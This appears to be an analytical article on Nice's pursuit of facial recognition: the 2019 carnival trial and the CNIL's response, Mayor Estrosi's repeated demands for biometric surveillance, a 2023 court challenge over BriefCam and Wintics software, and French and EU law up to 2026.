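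On 18 February Estrosi announced on Twitter that the city had received "authorisation" for the first time. The CNIL corrected him the next day in nine tweets, which Nice-Premium reported. The CNIL has not given prior authorisation for biometric systems since the GDPR came into application. It also said that the rush had left little room for a thorough analysis and that the project could not go beyond "a simple test". Estrosi was exaggerating, but the regulator had seen the plan and had not objected to a trial based on consent. His claim spread, with The Connexion reporting that the city had "permission" and Rowland still writing months later that the CNIL and the Interior Ministry had authorised the test.

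The CNIL's distinction depends on the purpose of the processing. The GDPR generally prohibits using biometric data to identify people but allows it with their explicit consent. Consent can work in a test because volunteers play the wanted people, spectators can choose another lane, and nobody faces real police action. If the police used the same software to find suspects, the Police-Justice Directive would apply, and consent would not be enough. Wanted people will not agree to be on a watch list, and the software cannot find them without also scanning everyone around them. The CNIL therefore held that real use would need at least a decree issued after consulting the Conseil d'État, or a law. Estrosi's letter relied on the city's security powers, but the test was lawful under the GDPR only because it was not a security operation.

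### How good was the consent?

The sign at the entrance, Ville de Nice's *Expérimentation de reconnaissance faciale* (2019), said that visitors who entered through that part of E4 accepted the processing of their facial template. It also indicated the other lane and said the data would be deleted within four hours. Walking past a sign is weak evidence of explicit consent. The city strengthened that evidence with staff who explained the test, leaflets in four languages and the bracelet, though one of the reception staff wrote that wearing the bracelet was optional.

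Another wrote that some visitors had walked towards the test area without knowing what it was and went in after an explanation. Others were not particularly in favour of facial recognition but thought the queue moved faster. A shorter wait is a minor inducement and probably does not invalidate consent, but it makes the 5,000 bracelets a poor measure of public support. The city does not explain how staff kept children out of the lane at a family event.

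A more serious doubt concerns a test outside the carnival. Rowland reports that Nice also ran the software on footage of the city's half-marathon, where it picked out Estrosi among the runners. To find one runner, the software has to analyse the other runners' faces, and there is no sign that anyone asked for their consent. Without their explicit consent, the CNIL's reasoning about the carnival would not cover this test.

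### What La Quadrature obtained

La Quadrature sent one of its document requests to the CNIL. On 7 March the CNIL released Estrosi's letter and its own reply, but withheld the impact assessment because the latest version it had, from 12 February, was unfinished. It passed the request on to the city, which later released an assessment along with the signs.

La Quadrature saw a contradiction in the CNIL's position. The regulator had told Nice that updating the assessment was "imperative", then told La Quadrature that the city did not have to send the CNIL the new version, because the GDPR requires this only when an assessment finds a high risk. The two statements are legally compatible, because an assessment can be compulsory and still conclude that safeguards have reduced the risk enough. But La Quadrature had found a real gap in practice, because the regulator had no completed document during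 the sessions to show that the safeguards it had asked for were in place. The assessment still needed changes the day before the first session, and the CNIL had not received the corrected version by early March, two weeks after the trial ended.

La Quadrature also planned to request the results after a television report put the success rate at close to 100%. In October 2019, Biometric Update's *Regulation and safeguards for facial recognition pondered in France, China, and Jamaica* reported that the authorities considered the trial a success but that the details were still not public.

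### The CNIL's verdict and its conditions for experiments

The city sent its report to the CNIL in July 2019. According to Le Monde, cited by Dubedout, the CNIL replied by email that it lacked the information to complete an evaluation. It found no figures on how well the system worked or on the practical consequences of any bias related to sex or skin colour. The criticism was justified, since the city had not published the make-up of its panel. A group of 50 is also too small to reveal much about bias. If five of its members had dark skin and the software found all five, the miss rate for dark-skinned people could still be as high as 45%.

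In a paper of 15 November 2019, the CNIL still listed the carnival trial among the uses it had accepted, as a test on volunteers "with no operational implications". This approval covered the trial's legal set-up and did not resolve the objection to its results.

The paper also set conditions for later experiments. Its English summary, CNIL's *Facial recognition* (2019), requires organisers, even for an experiment, to show case by case that the technology is needed, use proportionate means, protect children and respect people's control over their data. Inside Privacy's *French Supervisory Authority Publishes Guidance on Facial Recognition* adds that a trial is acceptable only if less intrusive means are inadequate, and that it must have a precise timetable and must not serve to accustom people to surveillance.

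The carnival trial was short, confined to one entrance and conducted openly, so it would have met several of these conditions. The case for need was weaker, because the city never compared the software with alternatives such as giving officers at the gates a photograph of the missing child. The condition about accustoming people to surveillance is harder to judge, since it depends partly on motive. The CNIL wrote that the public debate should not be solely about how to make the technology acceptable to citizens. Nice had called its own questionnaire an "acceptability survey" and said in its report that the results would help in drafting a law.

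## Estrosi's case for biometric surveillance in speeches, proposals and court filings

In the spring of 2016, almost three years before the carnival trial, Estrosi asked for facial recognition at the fan zone where supporters would watch the Euro 2016 football tournament. Nice-Premium's *Euro 2016* describes a demonstration in the control room, where a green square among red ones on the screen marked a potential danger. An operator then described the person to officers on the spot, who made the arrest. Real use required a link to police files, so Estrosi wrote to the prime minister, Manuel Valls, to ask for a change in the law. "We don't fight a war with peace laws," he said, adding that people who were not on file had nothing to fear.

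Two members of his party took the request to parliament. In late April, Philippe Vitel asked whether the government would give Estrosi access to the "S" file, which covers people whom the intelligence services consider a possible threat to state security. *Sécurité de l'Euro 2016*, the Assemblée nationale's record, shows that the sports minister talked about funding instead of answering. On 1 June, Marine Brenier called the Nice system operational and asked why the government would not authorise it.

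The Assemblée nationale's *Dispositif de reconnaissance faciale* records a fuller answer to her from the interior minister, Bernard Cazeneuve. He saw real operational value in the technology but two legal obstacles. A Constitutional Council decision of March 2012 had severely restricted files that use this kind of technology, and the 2010 rules for the national file of wanted people forbade its use for facial recognition. He said that the software was useless without police files and that the government had begun work on the rules.

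All this happened before the lorry attack of 14 July 2016, which strengthened a demand Estrosi was already making. In December 2018 he asked the prefect for the list of Nice residents flagged "S" for Islamist radicalisation. He wanted to follow their movements with facial recognition, according to INA, but the prefect refused.

### Emotions on the tram

In January 2019, news emerged of a possible test of software to detect stress or anxiety in tram passengers' faces. Opposition councillors took the matter to the CNIL. At a press conference the following month, reported by Nice-Premium, Estrosi said the press had caricatured the tool, which came from the company Two-i. He said operators would see coloured dots based on seven emotions, never individual faces, and that ten people in a group showing up in red would be an alarm signal.

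This answer concerns only the operator's screen. The display protects passengers from a curious operator, but the software must still find and analyse a passenger's face to colour a dot. The tool would differ from facial recognition, because it would not need to identify anyone. David Nakache of Tous Citoyens objected more fundamentally that the authorities would go from judging only acts to evaluating everyone's behaviour, everywhere, all the time.

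It is also unclear what an operator would learn from ten red dots, since ten angry passengers may be about to fight or may be annoyed that their tram is twenty minutes late. A useful trial would have checked whether the dots revealed trouble sooner than a call from the driver. Later in 2019 a member of the city's staff told Rowland that the trial was still planned, but it does not appear to have taken place.

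### The law the city proposed

The city's June 2019 report on the carnival ends by proposing two changes in the law. The first would amend the 1978 data protection act to allow tests of new technology in real conditions. Organisers would report their results, with the CNIL involved, and a new committee would give a favourable, reserved or unfavourable opinion on making the tool permanent. A decree could then follow.

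The second change was a law to authorise facial recognition in public places, both live and on recordings, starting with an experimental phase. It would define where the police could use the software (such as in shopping centres and stadiums), which files they could search, and who could operate it or see the data. The city wanted the law within a few months, so that the 2024 Olympics would use "mature" technology and not become a testing ground.

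This proposal is more careful than Estrosi's speeches. It provides for evaluation before permanent use, and the committee could give an unfavourable opinion. But the city left the hardest choices undecided. It did not propose a maximum length for a watch list, a minimum seriousness for the offence, approval by a judge, or an error rate at which a trial would count as a failure. It also did not say that an unfavourable opinion would block the decree.

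In the report's survey of foreign law, the city also wrongly described San Francisco's ban on police use of facial recognition as an idea under discussion and said that the law there had not changed. San Francisco had adopted the ban in May 2019, the month before the date on the report.

### From the CNIL's refusal to the Olympics law

On 29 October 2019 the CNIL objected to facial recognition at the entrances of two lycées, one of them in Nice. Estrosi replied on Twitter that the decision rested on "outdated principles" and that the CNIL seemed stuck in the 20th century, as AFP's *La Cnil s'oppose à la reconnaissance faciale à l'entrée des lycées* (2019) reports. The next day Nice-Matin quoted him as calling for reforms "to reduce the influence of the CNIL". This quotation is secondhand, from an unsigned text by opponents on the Technopolice forum, *La reconnaissance faciale, ce sont les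 hommes du XIXème siècle*, but the text gives the newspaper and the date, and the words are consistent with his tweet.

Three weeks later, Brenier again asked for a law, citing the carnival and the coming Olympics. In the Assemblée nationale's *Reconnaissance faciale*, Laurent Nunez, then a junior interior minister, replied that the carnival trial was more a test of whether a device worked than preparation of an operational tool. He promised to consider the subject in a white paper and advised caution.

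On 29 October 2020 a man killed three people at the Notre-Dame basilica in Nice. Estrosi called for "no rights for enemies of the law". He listed facial recognition alongside deprivation of nationality, faster expulsions and reduced asylum rights, according to Biometric Update's *French politicians call for face biometrics and AI surveillance tools*.

His next prominent demand concerned crowd disorder, not terrorism. After the disorder at the Stade de France, near Paris, in May 2022, he told the radio station Europe 1 that facial recognition would have let the police arrest troublemakers later instead of risking injuries by arresting 1,000 or 2,000 people on the spot. In the same interview, covered in Biometric Update's *Mayor of Nice calls for deployment of facial recognition*, he called the CNIL a "dusty institution". The disorder was a poor example to use in arguing for a new law, because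 French police could already compare a suspect's picture with the national criminal records database during an investigation. In its own 2019 report, the city acknowledged that state forces had such a tool. A new law would matter for spotting banned supporters live at the gates.

In September 2023, four months after parliament passed a law on algorithmic surveillance for the Olympics, the local branch of the LDH complained on the Technopolice forum that Estrosi was already moving to "the next stage". *Nous voilà prévenus !* (LDH-Nice, 2023) responded to a Nice-Matin article and added that he was known for thunderous declarations with no follow-up. His last major clash with the CNIL, in 2025, was over an algorithm that detected vehicles parked outside schools. Nice-Premium's *Video surveillance in front of schools* reports that he announced an appeal to the Conseil d'État, which the city later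 lost.

### The argument and the answer to it

Estrosi's statements make a stronger case together than separately. Nice has suffered two deadly attacks in a decade. The state keeps files on people it considers dangerous, and some of them may walk past the city's cameras every day. After the carnival, one control-room operator wrote that without the software, wanted people could pass unnoticed by staff. Police officers are already allowed to search a crowd for a face in a photograph, and software would let them search for more faces with less fatigue. It could also limit the intrusion, since Confidentia offers a mode that blurs everyone except the person sought. If the law forbids realistic tests, nobody can find out whether police should use the tool.

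Polls other than the city's own survey also show public support. A note by the Gendarmerie nationale cites a 2013 Ipsos poll in which 72% favoured CCTV with facial recognition, and a June 2017 Odoxa poll in which 85% favoured detecting people flagged "S" at large events. According to the note, young people and minorities feel more threatened by misuse, and support is massive only when the aim is to reduce a serious risk that is well defined in time and place. A fan zone meets that condition, but the permanent city-wide network Estrosi wanted in 2019 does not.

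The forum text responds that politicians and industry get the public used to facial recognition step by step, as they did with CCTV, and that schools are a good place for them to start. It compares Estrosi's attack on the CNIL to breaking the thermometer to bring down a fever. It describes the real project as permanent, automated and invisible surveillance of the whole population.

La Quadrature du Net's *Pourquoi nous sommes contre la reconnaissance faciale* (2026) takes the strictest position, rejecting any improvement of the legal framework and demanding an outright ban. The association republished the text in November 2026, after the justice minister, Gérald Darmanin, announced that the authorities would use facial recognition to identify participants in a protest movement. That announcement supports the fear that a tool defended as a response to terrorism will spread to political uses,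 though the decision was made nationally, not in Nice.

Estrosi's terrorism argument is the easiest part of his case to check, and it is weaker than it sounds. Facial recognition can match only people on its watch list. Biometric Update cites a Politico report that neither attacker in two deadly attacks in France shortly before November 2020 appeared to be in a police database. Grégory Pezet, who ran the Nice control room, told Rowland that the cameras could not stop the 2016 attack because nobody had seen the lorry do anything unusual beforehand. After the basilica attack, Roussel, Reporty's critic in parliament, said that Nice, the "showcase of video surveillance", had not been spared (Assemblée nationale's *Mesures pour renforcer la sécurité*). A future attacker could still be on file, but the attacks in Nice are poor evidence for facial recognition.

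The opponents also use a weak statistic. The forum text credits human intelligence with foiling 58 of 59 planned attacks in France over six years, but cites no source. If the figure is right, it shows that intelligence work matters, but not what live facial recognition would add, because the software was not in use and could not have foiled any of the attacks.

The claim about normalisation can be partly tested, and the evidence is mixed. Parliament authorised a trial of algorithmic surveillance and has since prolonged it, much as the campaigners predicted. But ten years after Estrosi's first request, live facial recognition on city cameras is still illegal in France. If normalisation were as strong as the campaigners claimed, the country should have gone further by now.

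Blurring the other faces on a screen does not stop the software from analysing them. Whether this amounts to "permanent identification" depends on how long the watch list is and how soon the system deletes faces that do not match. Most passers-by would remain anonymous in practice if the list held twenty missing people and the system deleted other faces immediately, but almost nobody would if the list were the national identity card file. The campaigners' best reply is that the same cameras and software can work with either list, so anonymity depends on rules that a later government can change.

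### BriefCam and Wintics in court

On 14 November 2023 the investigative outlet Disclose reported that the national police and many municipal forces were illegally using video analysis software from BriefCam that could perform facial recognition. Within a week, three groups of claimants took Nice to its administrative court. The LDH and the trade union federation Solidaires brought one case, with support from the CGT union. The LDH also brought a second with a magistrates' union, an association for constitutional freedoms and an individual. A lawyers' union brought the third.

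The claimants used an emergency procedure in which a judge can order a public body to stop a serious and manifestly illegal breach of a fundamental freedom. They asked the judge to make Nice stop using BriefCam and place its copy of the software in the CNIL's custody. The LDH and Solidaires requested the same measures against Wintics, another video analysis program, and asked the judge to forbid the city from deploying it if it was not yet in use. At the hearing, the claimants extended their request to any facial recognition software. The Tribunal administratif de Nice's *Ordonnance du 23 novembre 2023* (2023) rejected all the requests and ordered the claimants to pay the city €3,000 in costs.

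The city said in its defence that it no longer used BriefCam. It said it had used the software in the past, "notably" as an experiment during Euro 2016 and at the 2019 carnival, but had never activated the licence for facial recognition. The facial recognition at the carnival, it said, had run on AnyVision. The city's three defences, all filed on 22 November, have the same wording on this point, and the statements are compatible if BriefCam did a different job at the carnival. In 2019 Pezet told Rowland about software that could search for, say, a person in a white shirt and black trousers carrying a case, or for a white van. He considered this legal because it did not target a specific individual. He did not name the product, but BriefCam could have done this kind of work.

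The defence is harder to reconcile with what Estrosi and his allies said in 2016. He had presented a facial recognition system in the control room, Brenier had called it operational, and Cazeneuve had spoken of facial recognition "as practised in Nice". In 2023 the city mentioned only the carnival as a past use of the technique. If the city never activated BriefCam's face licence, the 2016 demonstration ran on another program or on a supplier's licence, or was little more than a staged display. It is unclear from the city's defence which of these happened. The judge also left out the word "notably", so the ruling reads as if Euro 2016 and the carnival were the only two occasions, although the city's wording had allowed for others.

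The city's defence filing is an interested party's account, but it is good evidence for the two past uses of BriefCam it admits, which the city had no obvious reason to invent. Its denials need more support. The judge cited an email from the city's deputy director of information systems, dated the day of the hearing, and his order mentions no inspection of the software. He found that press reports about police forces in general did not establish that Nice was currently using facial recognition. The ruling was reasonable given the thin evidence, but it is provisional and concerns November 2023, not the seven years before. The city's lawyer argued that people with doubts should go to the CNIL, which, according to the claimants, had already opened its own inquiry.

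An inactive licence also doesn't mean that the program lacks the function. If the function is already built in, turning it on may take only a payment and a key, and nobody in the street would notice. The judge was right that owning such a program does not prove its use, but licence records and access logs would be much better evidence of whether it was used than an email.

The city said that it had bought Wintics software for the Olympic trial and had not yet deployed it. According to an ActuIA report that seems to predate the lawsuit, Estrosi announced that 32 traffic cameras would receive a Wintics program to count and classify pedestrians, cars and scooters. That may have been a separate contract or a plan that had not yet started, so it is safest to read the city's statement as applying only to the Olympic system.

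### What the law allows now

The law of 19 May 2023 gave Estrosi part of what his city had proposed, a trial in real conditions before the Olympics. It allowed software to analyse images from cameras and drones at and around large events and on public transport, looking for things like abandoned luggage or a sudden crowd movement. According to Vie publique (2023), the software could not use facial recognition, biometric identification or any biometric data. The Conseil constitutionnel's *Décision n° 2023-850 DC du 17 mai 2023* (2023) had upheld the provision two days earlier, with reservations on its interpretation. In committee, the member of parliament Philippe Latombe pointed out that facial recognition faced a second barrier besides the ban, because it needs files to compare faces with and the state holds them (Assemblée nationale). Cazeneuve had told Nice much the same in 2016.

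The trial was due to end on 31 March 2025, according to Revue Politique. An official evaluation committee reported in January 2025 (Comité d'évaluation, 2025), and the French press described the results as uneven across operators and uses. Supporters in parliament concluded that the trial had been too short. A bill for the 2030 Winter Olympics included an extension, and one member told the law committee that the trial was right to stop in 2028, before the Games, because an experiment should not go on forever (Assemblée nationale).

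In the summer of 2026, parliament adopted the RIPOST security law, sponsored by Nunez, by then interior minister. La Quadrature du Net's *Loi RIPOST adoptée* (2026) lists algorithmic surveillance first among the law's measures and notes that the Constitutional Council upheld almost all of the law. *Facial Recognition CCTV Ban* (2026), from the facial recognition vendor CaraComp, says that the law extends the limit on facial recognition in algorithmic CCTV to 31 December 2030. If the trial now ends on that date too, it will have lasted more than seven years, although it was designed for the summer of 2024.

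The EU's AI Act adds limits that French lawmakers cannot remove. Since February 2025 it has banned police from using real-time biometric identification in public places, with exceptions for three purposes. Police may use it to carry out targeted searches for missing people and victims of crimes such as abduction, to prevent a specific and imminent threat to life or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack, or to find suspects in listed serious crimes. A member state must first pass a law allowing any of these uses, and a judge or an independent authority must normally approve each use in advance.

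Estrosi's example of a missing child could therefore qualify, as could a search for a named terrorist suspect. Permanently scanning a stadium for banned supporters could not, nor could routinely monitoring everyone flagged "S" without a specific threat. The tram project falls under separate rules on emotion recognition, which the Act bans at work and in schools but mostly permits elsewhere as a high-risk use.

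### The change of mayor

Estrosi lost office before any such law was passed. Éric Ciotti, a former ally who leads a right-wing party allied with the National Rally, came first in the opening round of the March 2026 municipal election and faced him in a three-way run-off, according to headlines collected in CNews' *Christian Estrosi*. Ciotti then succeeded him as mayor. There is little evidence so far of what Ciotti plans to do with the cameras, or whether he will press for facial recognition as Estrosi did. Facial recognition would require a national law and access to the state's files, so he cannot authorise it himself, but he can decide whether Nice asks to join the extended trial of algorithmic surveillance and whether the city publishes the results.
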